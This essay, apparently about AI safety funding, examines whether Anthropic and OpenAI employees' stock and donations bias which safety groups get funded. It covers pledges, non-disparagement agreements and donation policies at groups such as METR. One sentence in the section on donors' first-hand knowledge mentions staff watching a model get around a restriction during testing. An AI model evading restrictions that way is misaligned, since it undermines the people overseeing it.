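The donors may hold unusual views for their field before they earn anything. Suppose half of 100 people who work on AI safety think companies should stop building more powerful models. Five of those 50 join an AI company anyway, as do 20 of the other 50. If stock then makes all 25 rich, only a fifth of the new donors want companies to stop, compared with half of the field they came from, even though nobody has changed their mind. A commenter on the essay suggested that this selection at hiring matters more than any change in people's views once they have the job, and the essay's writer conceded the point.

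Employees who leave over safety concerns make the remaining group more uniform. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, quit Anthropic over such concerns in September 2026 and joined more than 100 protesters outside its headquarters on the day of the IPO, according to Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026). Anyone who resigns early on principle gives up unvested shares and the company's match on them, so more of the money ends up with people who were comfortable staying.

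Many of the employees can reasonably reply that they took the job because of the risks. Nolan reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, and that its founders left OpenAI mainly because they thought its leaders weren't taking safety seriously enough. Early staff also have the most money to give, so the biggest donors are probably much more worried about AI than the average engineer.

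Donors who work in the AI industry know its risks at first hand. Those who have watched a model get around a restriction during testing don't need a charity to explain why that matters. The Stanford philosopher Leif Wenar told Transformer that Anthropic's employees are smart and morally motivated, and he expects them mostly to honour their pledges. But he warns that they will find it hard to resist competitive pressures in their industry unless something holds the whole industry to account.

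This reply answers the charge that the donors are ignorant or don't care. It does less about the lopsided group in the example. All 25 people could be experts who worry about AI every day, but by taking the job, most of them have still shown that they think it is better for careful people to build these systems than for them to refuse.

### Judging the risks of one's own employer

A person's views can also shift after they join an AI company. By one estimate, Anthropic employees other than the founders held an average of $44 million each in stock at the IPO price. A safety finding that lowered the share price by 1% would have cost the average holder $440,000.

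In late 2025 Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy for a job at Anthropic helping to design Claude's character. A reader of his announcement, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, asked why someone in that role would be comfortable taking equity. The reader thought a person who judges whether a model is safe to train or release shouldn't stand to lose a lot of money by judging it unsafe. The same reasoning applies to a donor with a similar stake who is deciding whether to fund research that might show a model is unsafe.

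An Anthropic employee replied in the discussion that they had never noticed their equity affecting them when they argued internally for things that would cost the company money. Another reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences them. The employee agreed that outsiders had reason to doubt the claim, but thought other influences were far stronger, such as having a secure, prestigious job and living in Berkeley or San Francisco.

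One person's account of their own mind can't show that equity has little effect, but the comparison with other influences is still useful. If colleagues and friends shape a donor's judgement more than shares do, selling all the shares could leave most of the bias in place.

Holden Karnofsky's case shows how hard it is to spot motivated judgement from the outside. Karnofsky led the development of the latest version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing the risks of its models, and is married to the company's president. According to Transformer, Karnofsky has argued for approaches that help companies reduce risk without slowing down, which critics see as motivated reasoning. But someone with no stake in Anthropic could make the same argument, because companies are more likely to adopt measures that don't slow them down. The argument has to be judged on its merits,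 and a donor with Anthropic stock may be too quick to accept it.

### Whether a pledge removes the bias

Some employees have already promised much of their stock to charity, so a higher price for those shares won't make them richer. That is a fair reply to the suggestion that they are protecting their own wealth. But the amount charities receive still depends on the share price, and matching donations increase the amount at stake.

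An early employee with $10 million in stock can pledge half of it and have each pledged share matched with three more. The table shows how much each party would lose if the share price fell by 10%.

| | No pledge | Half pledged and matched |
|---|---|---|
| The employee loses | $1 million | $500,000 |
| Charities lose | Nothing | $2 million |

If the share price falls, the pledge halves the employee's personal loss, but charities lose four times as much as the employee does. If the employee cares about a dollar for charity at least a quarter as much as a dollar of their own, the pledge doesn't reduce their interest in a high share price. Many people who give away half of their stock probably care about charity more than that.

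The employee who discussed equity under Carlsmith's post has pledged half of their own equity and accepts part of this argument. They wrote that having donations "riding on Anthropic's success" is still a source of bias. But they estimated that they would have 99% as much altruistic reason to want Anthropic to succeed commercially if they owned no shares, because colleagues who together own far more stock would fund much the same causes.

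If that is right, the bias extends well beyond shareholders. Someone at a Berkeley research group who has never owned a share may also want Anthropic to do well, because they expect its employees to fund work they care about.

Donors who worry about AI also have a reason not to protect Anthropic, because more money for safety research is no use to them if the company earns it by making a catastrophe more likely. The pledge therefore leaves them with a trade-off they could easily misjudge, rather than the simple interest in protecting the company that a personal fortune might give them.

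### Groups that want AI development stopped

Commenters have been predicting for a year that these donors will avoid groups that want a pause in AI development. One commenter on Kaufman's *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) wrote that Anthropic's IPO probably wouldn't help people who favor PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI. Transformer expected little of the money to reach PauseAI, Evitable or MIRI. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has publicly accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her group because the funder serves Anthropic's interests.

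Elmore's accusation concerns a grantmaker, so it isn't direct evidence about employees. There is also some evidence against it: Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, gave $10 million to MIRI, which wants governments to halt work on more powerful AI. His personal gift doesn't prove that Coefficient treated PauseAI US fairly, but it shows that a donor whose fortune is partly tied to Anthropic can fund people who want Anthropic to stop.

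MIRI says its 2025 fundraiser was the strongest in its history and, with other gifts, roughly tripled its reserves. A group can therefore call for a halt to advanced AI development and still raise more money than before. How much of the money came from people at AI companies is unknown.

Some employees may be giving secretly to groups that campaign for a pause in AI development. One British group that campaigns for an international pause accepts gifts from AI company staff. It has found that much of the money it could raise depends on keeping donors' names from the public, and it considers fear of retaliation by an employer a legitimate reason for anonymity. The lack of known gifts from Anthropic staff to pause campaigns is therefore weak evidence that they don't make any.

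Even a reliable figure showing that employees gave very little to these groups would be hard to interpret. Employees might give little because they think a pause has no chance of happening, or because the match excludes political organisations. A fair test would compare them with donors who are just as worried about AI but own no AI stock, and nobody has that data.

### Employees who fund their employer's opponents

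Political donations offer a partial test because they are public. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wanted Alex Bores to lose the June 2026 primary for a New York congressional seat. Bores supported states' right to pass AI safety laws. Pho and Waldron (2026) found in *OpenAI workers ditched their boss’ politics for Anthropic’s* that OpenAI's top-donating employees had given hundreds of thousands of dollars to Bores and groups backing him.

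These donors are the clearest counterexample available. They held stock in a company whose president was on the other side, and they made gifts under their own names that might have led to stricter rules for it. Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms* reports that many employees of both companies also gave directly to campaigns. Candidates can spend that money on staff and rallies, but they can't coordinate with the political groups that run separate advertising.

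Anthropic's staff backed the same side as their chief executive, so their gifts are weaker evidence that they give independently of their employer, though the staff and the chief executive may sincerely agree. The OpenAI donors also supported regulation, which an AI company can survive. A gift to a campaign to shut down their employer would have been much stronger evidence of independence.

Employees' gifts are separate from company policy, and OpenAI at least has said so in writing. Its head of global affairs told staff in a memo that they could support whom they liked, but that the company would not fund political action committees for now, according to Gold's *Why OpenAI says it isn't spending on Super PACs*. A critic who treats every gift from an OpenAI engineer as OpenAI's money would reach the wrong conclusion about the Bores race.

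### Organisations that hope for gifts

Recipients might soften their criticism of AI companies without being asked. For example, a research group might conclude that Anthropic should stop a training run. Its director, knowing that several Anthropic employees are thinking about donating, might change "should stop" to "should consider further testing" in the final draft, and the employees would never hear about it.

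There is hardly any direct evidence about this kind of self-censorship because it leaves no record. Someone quoted by Transformer warned that critics could easily portray groups that take such money as a lobbying arm of Anthropic's shareholders. Readers would then trust a group's report in Anthropic's favour less, even if it were accurate, because they would wonder who had paid for it.

The best evidence against widespread self-censorship is how harshly people in the field talk about Anthropic. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who co-founded a group that sets safety benchmarks, told Nolan that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community" and that many researchers consider it the company most likely to get everyone killed. Several prominent people openly broke with Anthropic in the months before the IPO, when the prospect of gifts should have made them most cautious.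 But those who spoke out may never have expected any money, and reporters can't quote people who kept quiet.

SaferAI, which rates AI companies on safety, is a better test because its main funder, Jaan Tallinn, has a stake in Anthropic. He led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021, and an Anthropic researcher sits on SaferAI's advisory board. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* reports that SaferAI has nevertheless cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 and then to the equivalent of 1.7 out of 5. Anthropic still ranked first, so a sceptic could argue that the cuts did it little harm.

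### Charities that own AI company stock

A charity that holds Anthropic shares has a direct interest in the company's success. If a small evaluation group owned 10,000 shares at $100 each, publishing a report that lowered the price by 5% would cost the group $50,000, even if it had never met the donor.

Most AI safety groups should be able to avoid this, because they usually receive cash from a donor-advised fund (DAF) and can sell any shares they receive directly. The value of the gifts they have already received then no longer depends on the share price, but the value of future gifts still may. As Canelakes points out, the value of Anthropic's promised giving depends on its share price.

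Owning shares directly could also disqualify a group from some work. Anthropic's February 2026 policy recommends that AI companies have independent bodies review their safety claims, and requires that these bodies have no financial interest in Anthropic. A group that owns 10,000 Anthropic shares clearly fails that test, but one that gets 60% of its budget from Anthropic employees might pass, even though it has much more to lose. Karnofsky has acknowledged that employees may fund some nonprofits that might do these reviews.

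### Evidence from drug and device research

Medicine has much better evidence on whether money affects findings. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin, Mintzes and colleagues, 2017), a systematic review for the medical-evidence organisation Cochrane, combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. In the table, a risk ratio above 1 means that the outcome was more common in company-sponsored studies.

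| Outcome | Risk ratio | 95% confidence interval | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Results favour the product's effectiveness | 1.27 | 1.17 to 1.37 | 25 |
| Overall conclusions favour the product | 1.34 | 1.19 to 1.51 | 29 |
| Results on harms favour the product | 1.37 | 0.64 to 2.93 | 4 |
| Conclusions agree with the study's results | 0.83 | 0.70 to 0.98 | 6 |

The first ratio implies that if 50 of 100 independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 of 100 sponsored studies would. The reviewers rated the quality of this evidence as moderate and the quality of the evidence on conclusions as low. The figure for harms comes from only four papers and is too uncertain to show a difference.

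The sponsored studies did about as well as the others on the usual checks for bias, and better on blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who receives which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from something those checks miss. For example, a company might compare its drug with a weak rival in an otherwise well-run trial.

That finding suggests that good research methods alone wouldn't protect AI safety groups. A group could run every test carefully and still choose tests that companies are likely to pass. The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their results less often, so outside readers of a funded evaluation should check the data as well as the summary.

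But the size of the effect doesn't carry over to employees' gifts. A drug company often designs or runs the study, stands to gain or lose a lot from that one product, and may be the only sponsor. An engineer who gives $50,000 to a research group's general budget has no control over its next paper and owns a tiny part of the company. Thousands of engineers also disagree with one another more than people in a marketing department do.

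Anthropic's match makes the difference between employee gifts and company sponsorship smaller. When an early employee makes a fully matched gift, three-quarters of the stock comes from the company. The employee still decides where it goes, so it isn't company sponsorship in the sense that the medical studies use. But a nonprofit that refuses money from AI companies and accepts gifts from their staff has to decide whether to treat a matched gift as company money or as a staff gift.

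The gifts would also be more like company sponsorship if most employees let the same few advisers decide where to give, because a research group would then have one or two people to please instead of thousands.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used to put direct financial pressure on people who left. From at least 2017, it asked departing staff to sign agreements that barred them for life from criticising the company, according to *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*. Signers also promised not to do anything else that might damage its finances or reputation. If staff refused to sign, OpenAI threatened to take back their vested equity, worth millions of dollars for many of them, or to stop them from selling it.

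These terms could have affected donations as well as speech. If a former employee had used their OpenAI stock to fund a group that campaigned against the company, the gift might, on a broad reading, have counted as an action that damaged OpenAI's reputation. Nobody seems to have tested this, but the risk might have deterred a cautious donor with $5 million at stake.

Vox revealed the agreements on May 17, 2024, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. Even acknowledging that such an agreement existed violated it. Gizmodo describes further documents showing that OpenAI sometimes gave people only a week to sign. According to Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, Sam Altman replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that the clause should never have been in its documents. Altman also denied knowing about the clause, although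 his signature was reportedly on some of the papers that contained it.

OpenAI backed down within a week. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on May 23 the company told former employees it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. OpenAI also apologised in the memo for changing the language so late, according to NBC Los Angeles (2024). It said it would drop the non-disparagement clause from its standard paperwork and release former staff from it, except where the promise not to criticise was mutual, according to Quartz.

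OpenAI's threat to take former employees' stock may have had an effect even though the company never carried it out. A person who stays silent for five years to protect their stock gives the company no reason to take it. Former staff who remain under mutual non-disparagement agreements may still be careful about what they say.

Other constraints are milder. Carlsmith (2025) showed the post about joining Anthropic to the communications teams at both organisations before publishing it, though the views were Carlsmith's own. While Anthropic was private, an employee who announced a plan to donate $10 million might have seemed to hint at when the company would go public or how well it was doing. An OpenAI employee who wants to give stock to the company's critics still depends on OpenAI to open a donation window.

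### What recipients refuse

A charity can avoid some of these problems by turning the money down. The table shows what several organisations accept. The last three entries are as of March 2026.

| Organisation | Money from AI companies | Gifts from their employees |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Refuses, but uses free access to models | Refuses |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism | Refuses if the company builds or deploys leading models | Refuses for now |
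| Astralis Foundation | Not known | Refuses, according to Manifund |
| Epoch AI | Accepts | Not known |
| FAR.AI | Takes contract work, including tests of unreleased models | No published policy |
| Center for AI Safety | Not known | No published policy |
| MIRI | Not known | No published policy |

METR has become stricter over time about donations from AI company employees. In an earlier fundraising post, in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, Barnes said METR would accept gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts stayed below half of its funding. The rule METR gave Transformer in March 2026 still allowed gifts from some employees, but METR's *Why donate?* now rules out all donations "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees". "At the direction of" presumably covers grants that employees recommend from a donor-advised fund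 (DAF).

The case of pooled funds is less clear. METR lists Longview Philanthropy's pooled funds among its supporters. If an Anthropic employee gives to such a fund and its manager chooses METR, the manager rather than the employee has directed the grant. The wording seems to allow this unless METR or the fund has agreed to keep employees' money separate.

Refusing these gifts removes one reason for METR to go easy on a company, and METR can point to this when people doubt its findings. But it may also reduce METR's funding. Barnes wrote that METR competes with AI companies for researchers and that fundraising limits how many it can hire. An evaluator that accepts employees' money could offer better pay and grow faster, so a strict rule at one organisation may shift the field towards organisations without one.

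METR hasn't taken donations from AI companies, but it depends on them for free access to their models. A company that dislikes a report might be slower to provide access to its next model.

MIRI's lack of a published policy is easier to defend. MIRI invites gifts of stock on its donation page without excluding staff at AI companies. But it doesn't certify anyone's models as safe, and because it calls for a halt to AI development, it seems unlikely to soften its position to win over Anthropic's employees.

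### Disclosure, recusal and independent managers

Disclosure helps readers decide how far to trust a finding. In *We are committed to transparency*, FAR.AI, which does technical safety research, promises to name funders in the acknowledgements of its papers. Confidentiality agreements sometimes prevent it from discussing tests of unreleased models, but it says it will never sign one that would stop it from commenting freely on public models. The promise about public models may matter more than the one about funders, because it protects the group's ability to publish bad news.

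Disclosure is harder when money comes through a DAF, because the public may never learn the donor's name. As a compromise, the British pause group mentioned above asks anyone who gives more than £10,000 about major financial interests in AI, and its board decides whether to accept the gift. Outsiders still have to trust the board, but someone other than the fundraiser knows who the donor is.

A grantmaker with a conflict of interest can hand the decision to a colleague. Open Philanthropy's *Conflict of Interest Policy (Summary)* covers how staff should disclose and resolve conflicts when they investigate and recommend grants. Handing off the decision works well for a personal tie, such as a spouse who works at an AI company, but less well when every colleague expects that company's employees to become major donors.

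An employee who gives alone can still let an independent manager decide whether to fund groups that evaluate their employer or campaign against it. The manager needs to be free to make grants that the donor would dislike. If the donor can stop contributing after one such grant, the manager has the same incentive as a charity to avoid displeasing them. Committing in advance to several years of contributions would better protect the manager's independence.

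### Limits on what each employer's staff can give

A charity can cap each donor's share of its budget, but for this problem it should cap the combined share from each employer's staff. Fifty Anthropic employees who each provide 2% of a charity's income might all be offended by the same report. METR's old limit avoided this because it counted donations from all AI company employees together.

A limit of half is still high, because an evaluator that lost half its income would have to dismiss staff. A limit of 20%, with six months of spending in reserve, would let a group publish a damaging report about a company and survive losing every donor who works there. Small groups with few other supporters might be unable to meet this limit at first, but they could start with a higher one and lower it each year as they grow.

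### Moskovitz, Tuna and selling the stock

Donors can also address the conflict themselves. Moskovitz and Tuna gave up any personal profit from selling their Anthropic stake when they moved it into a nonprofit. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, according to a New York Times story excerpted by Jacobine (2026) in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*.

Since the transfer, the couple no longer get richer from that stake when the share price rises. The nonprofit still benefits when Anthropic does well, so they remain in much the same position as an employee who has pledged stock. Because nobody outside knows which nonprofit it is, a group that reviews Anthropic can't easily check whether its own grants come from those shares.

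Moskovitz's public statements are some evidence that a donor with a financial stake in the AI industry can still criticize it. He told the newspaper that the couple had invested to promote safety, and that Anthropic, where he was also a non-voting board observer, and its rivals should slow down and stop racing. An early investor with a Facebook fortune can say this more easily than an employee who still needs the job.

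Selling the stock and giving from the cash does more than moving it, because the charitable money then no longer depends on the company. Selling would also help with the worry raised in the discussion under Carlsmith's post, if staff who judge risks sold their own vested shares too. Selling wouldn't change their jobs, their friends or their colleagues' pledges, which the Anthropic employee in that discussion considered larger influences.

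In the same discussion, a participant suggested that keeping some equity could help an employee argue for costly safety measures inside the company, because colleagues may listen more to someone who would also lose money from them. Outside the company, the participant thought it better to have no stake, because the public struggles to tell what is in a company's interest.

### Money from outside the industry

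The strongest safeguard is for AI safety groups to have enough other funders to do without employees' gifts. METR shows that a well-known organisation can do this. Its supporters include the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation, the UK government's AI Security Institute and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street.

*EA as a Moloch nobody chose* offers a test for the whole field. If the worry is right, money from Anthropic stock should exceed 40% of funding for AI safety nonprofits within five years, and groups that recommend binding limits on AI companies should grow more slowly than the rest. Under the essay's test, the worry would be wrong if non-industry sources provided more than half of the money and groups published findings that led to binding limits on Anthropic.

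AI safety received about $1.6 billion this year. If other funding stayed at that level, employees' gifts would pass the first threshold, 40% of the total, at about $1.1 billion a year. A middle estimate of $1.7 billion would bring them to just over half. With a cautious estimate of $400 million, they would provide only a fifth, though the founders' money could add to that share.

A large share wouldn't prove that the money had distorted anything, since it could also mean that employees had been generous. The second prediction is more informative. Anyone can test it by comparing the budgets of groups that have called for binding limits with those of groups that mainly do evaluations companies volunteer for, over the next few years. If the groups that called for limits fall behind even where they do good work and can accept matched gifts, it will be much harder to explain the gap by honest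 differences of opinion alone.
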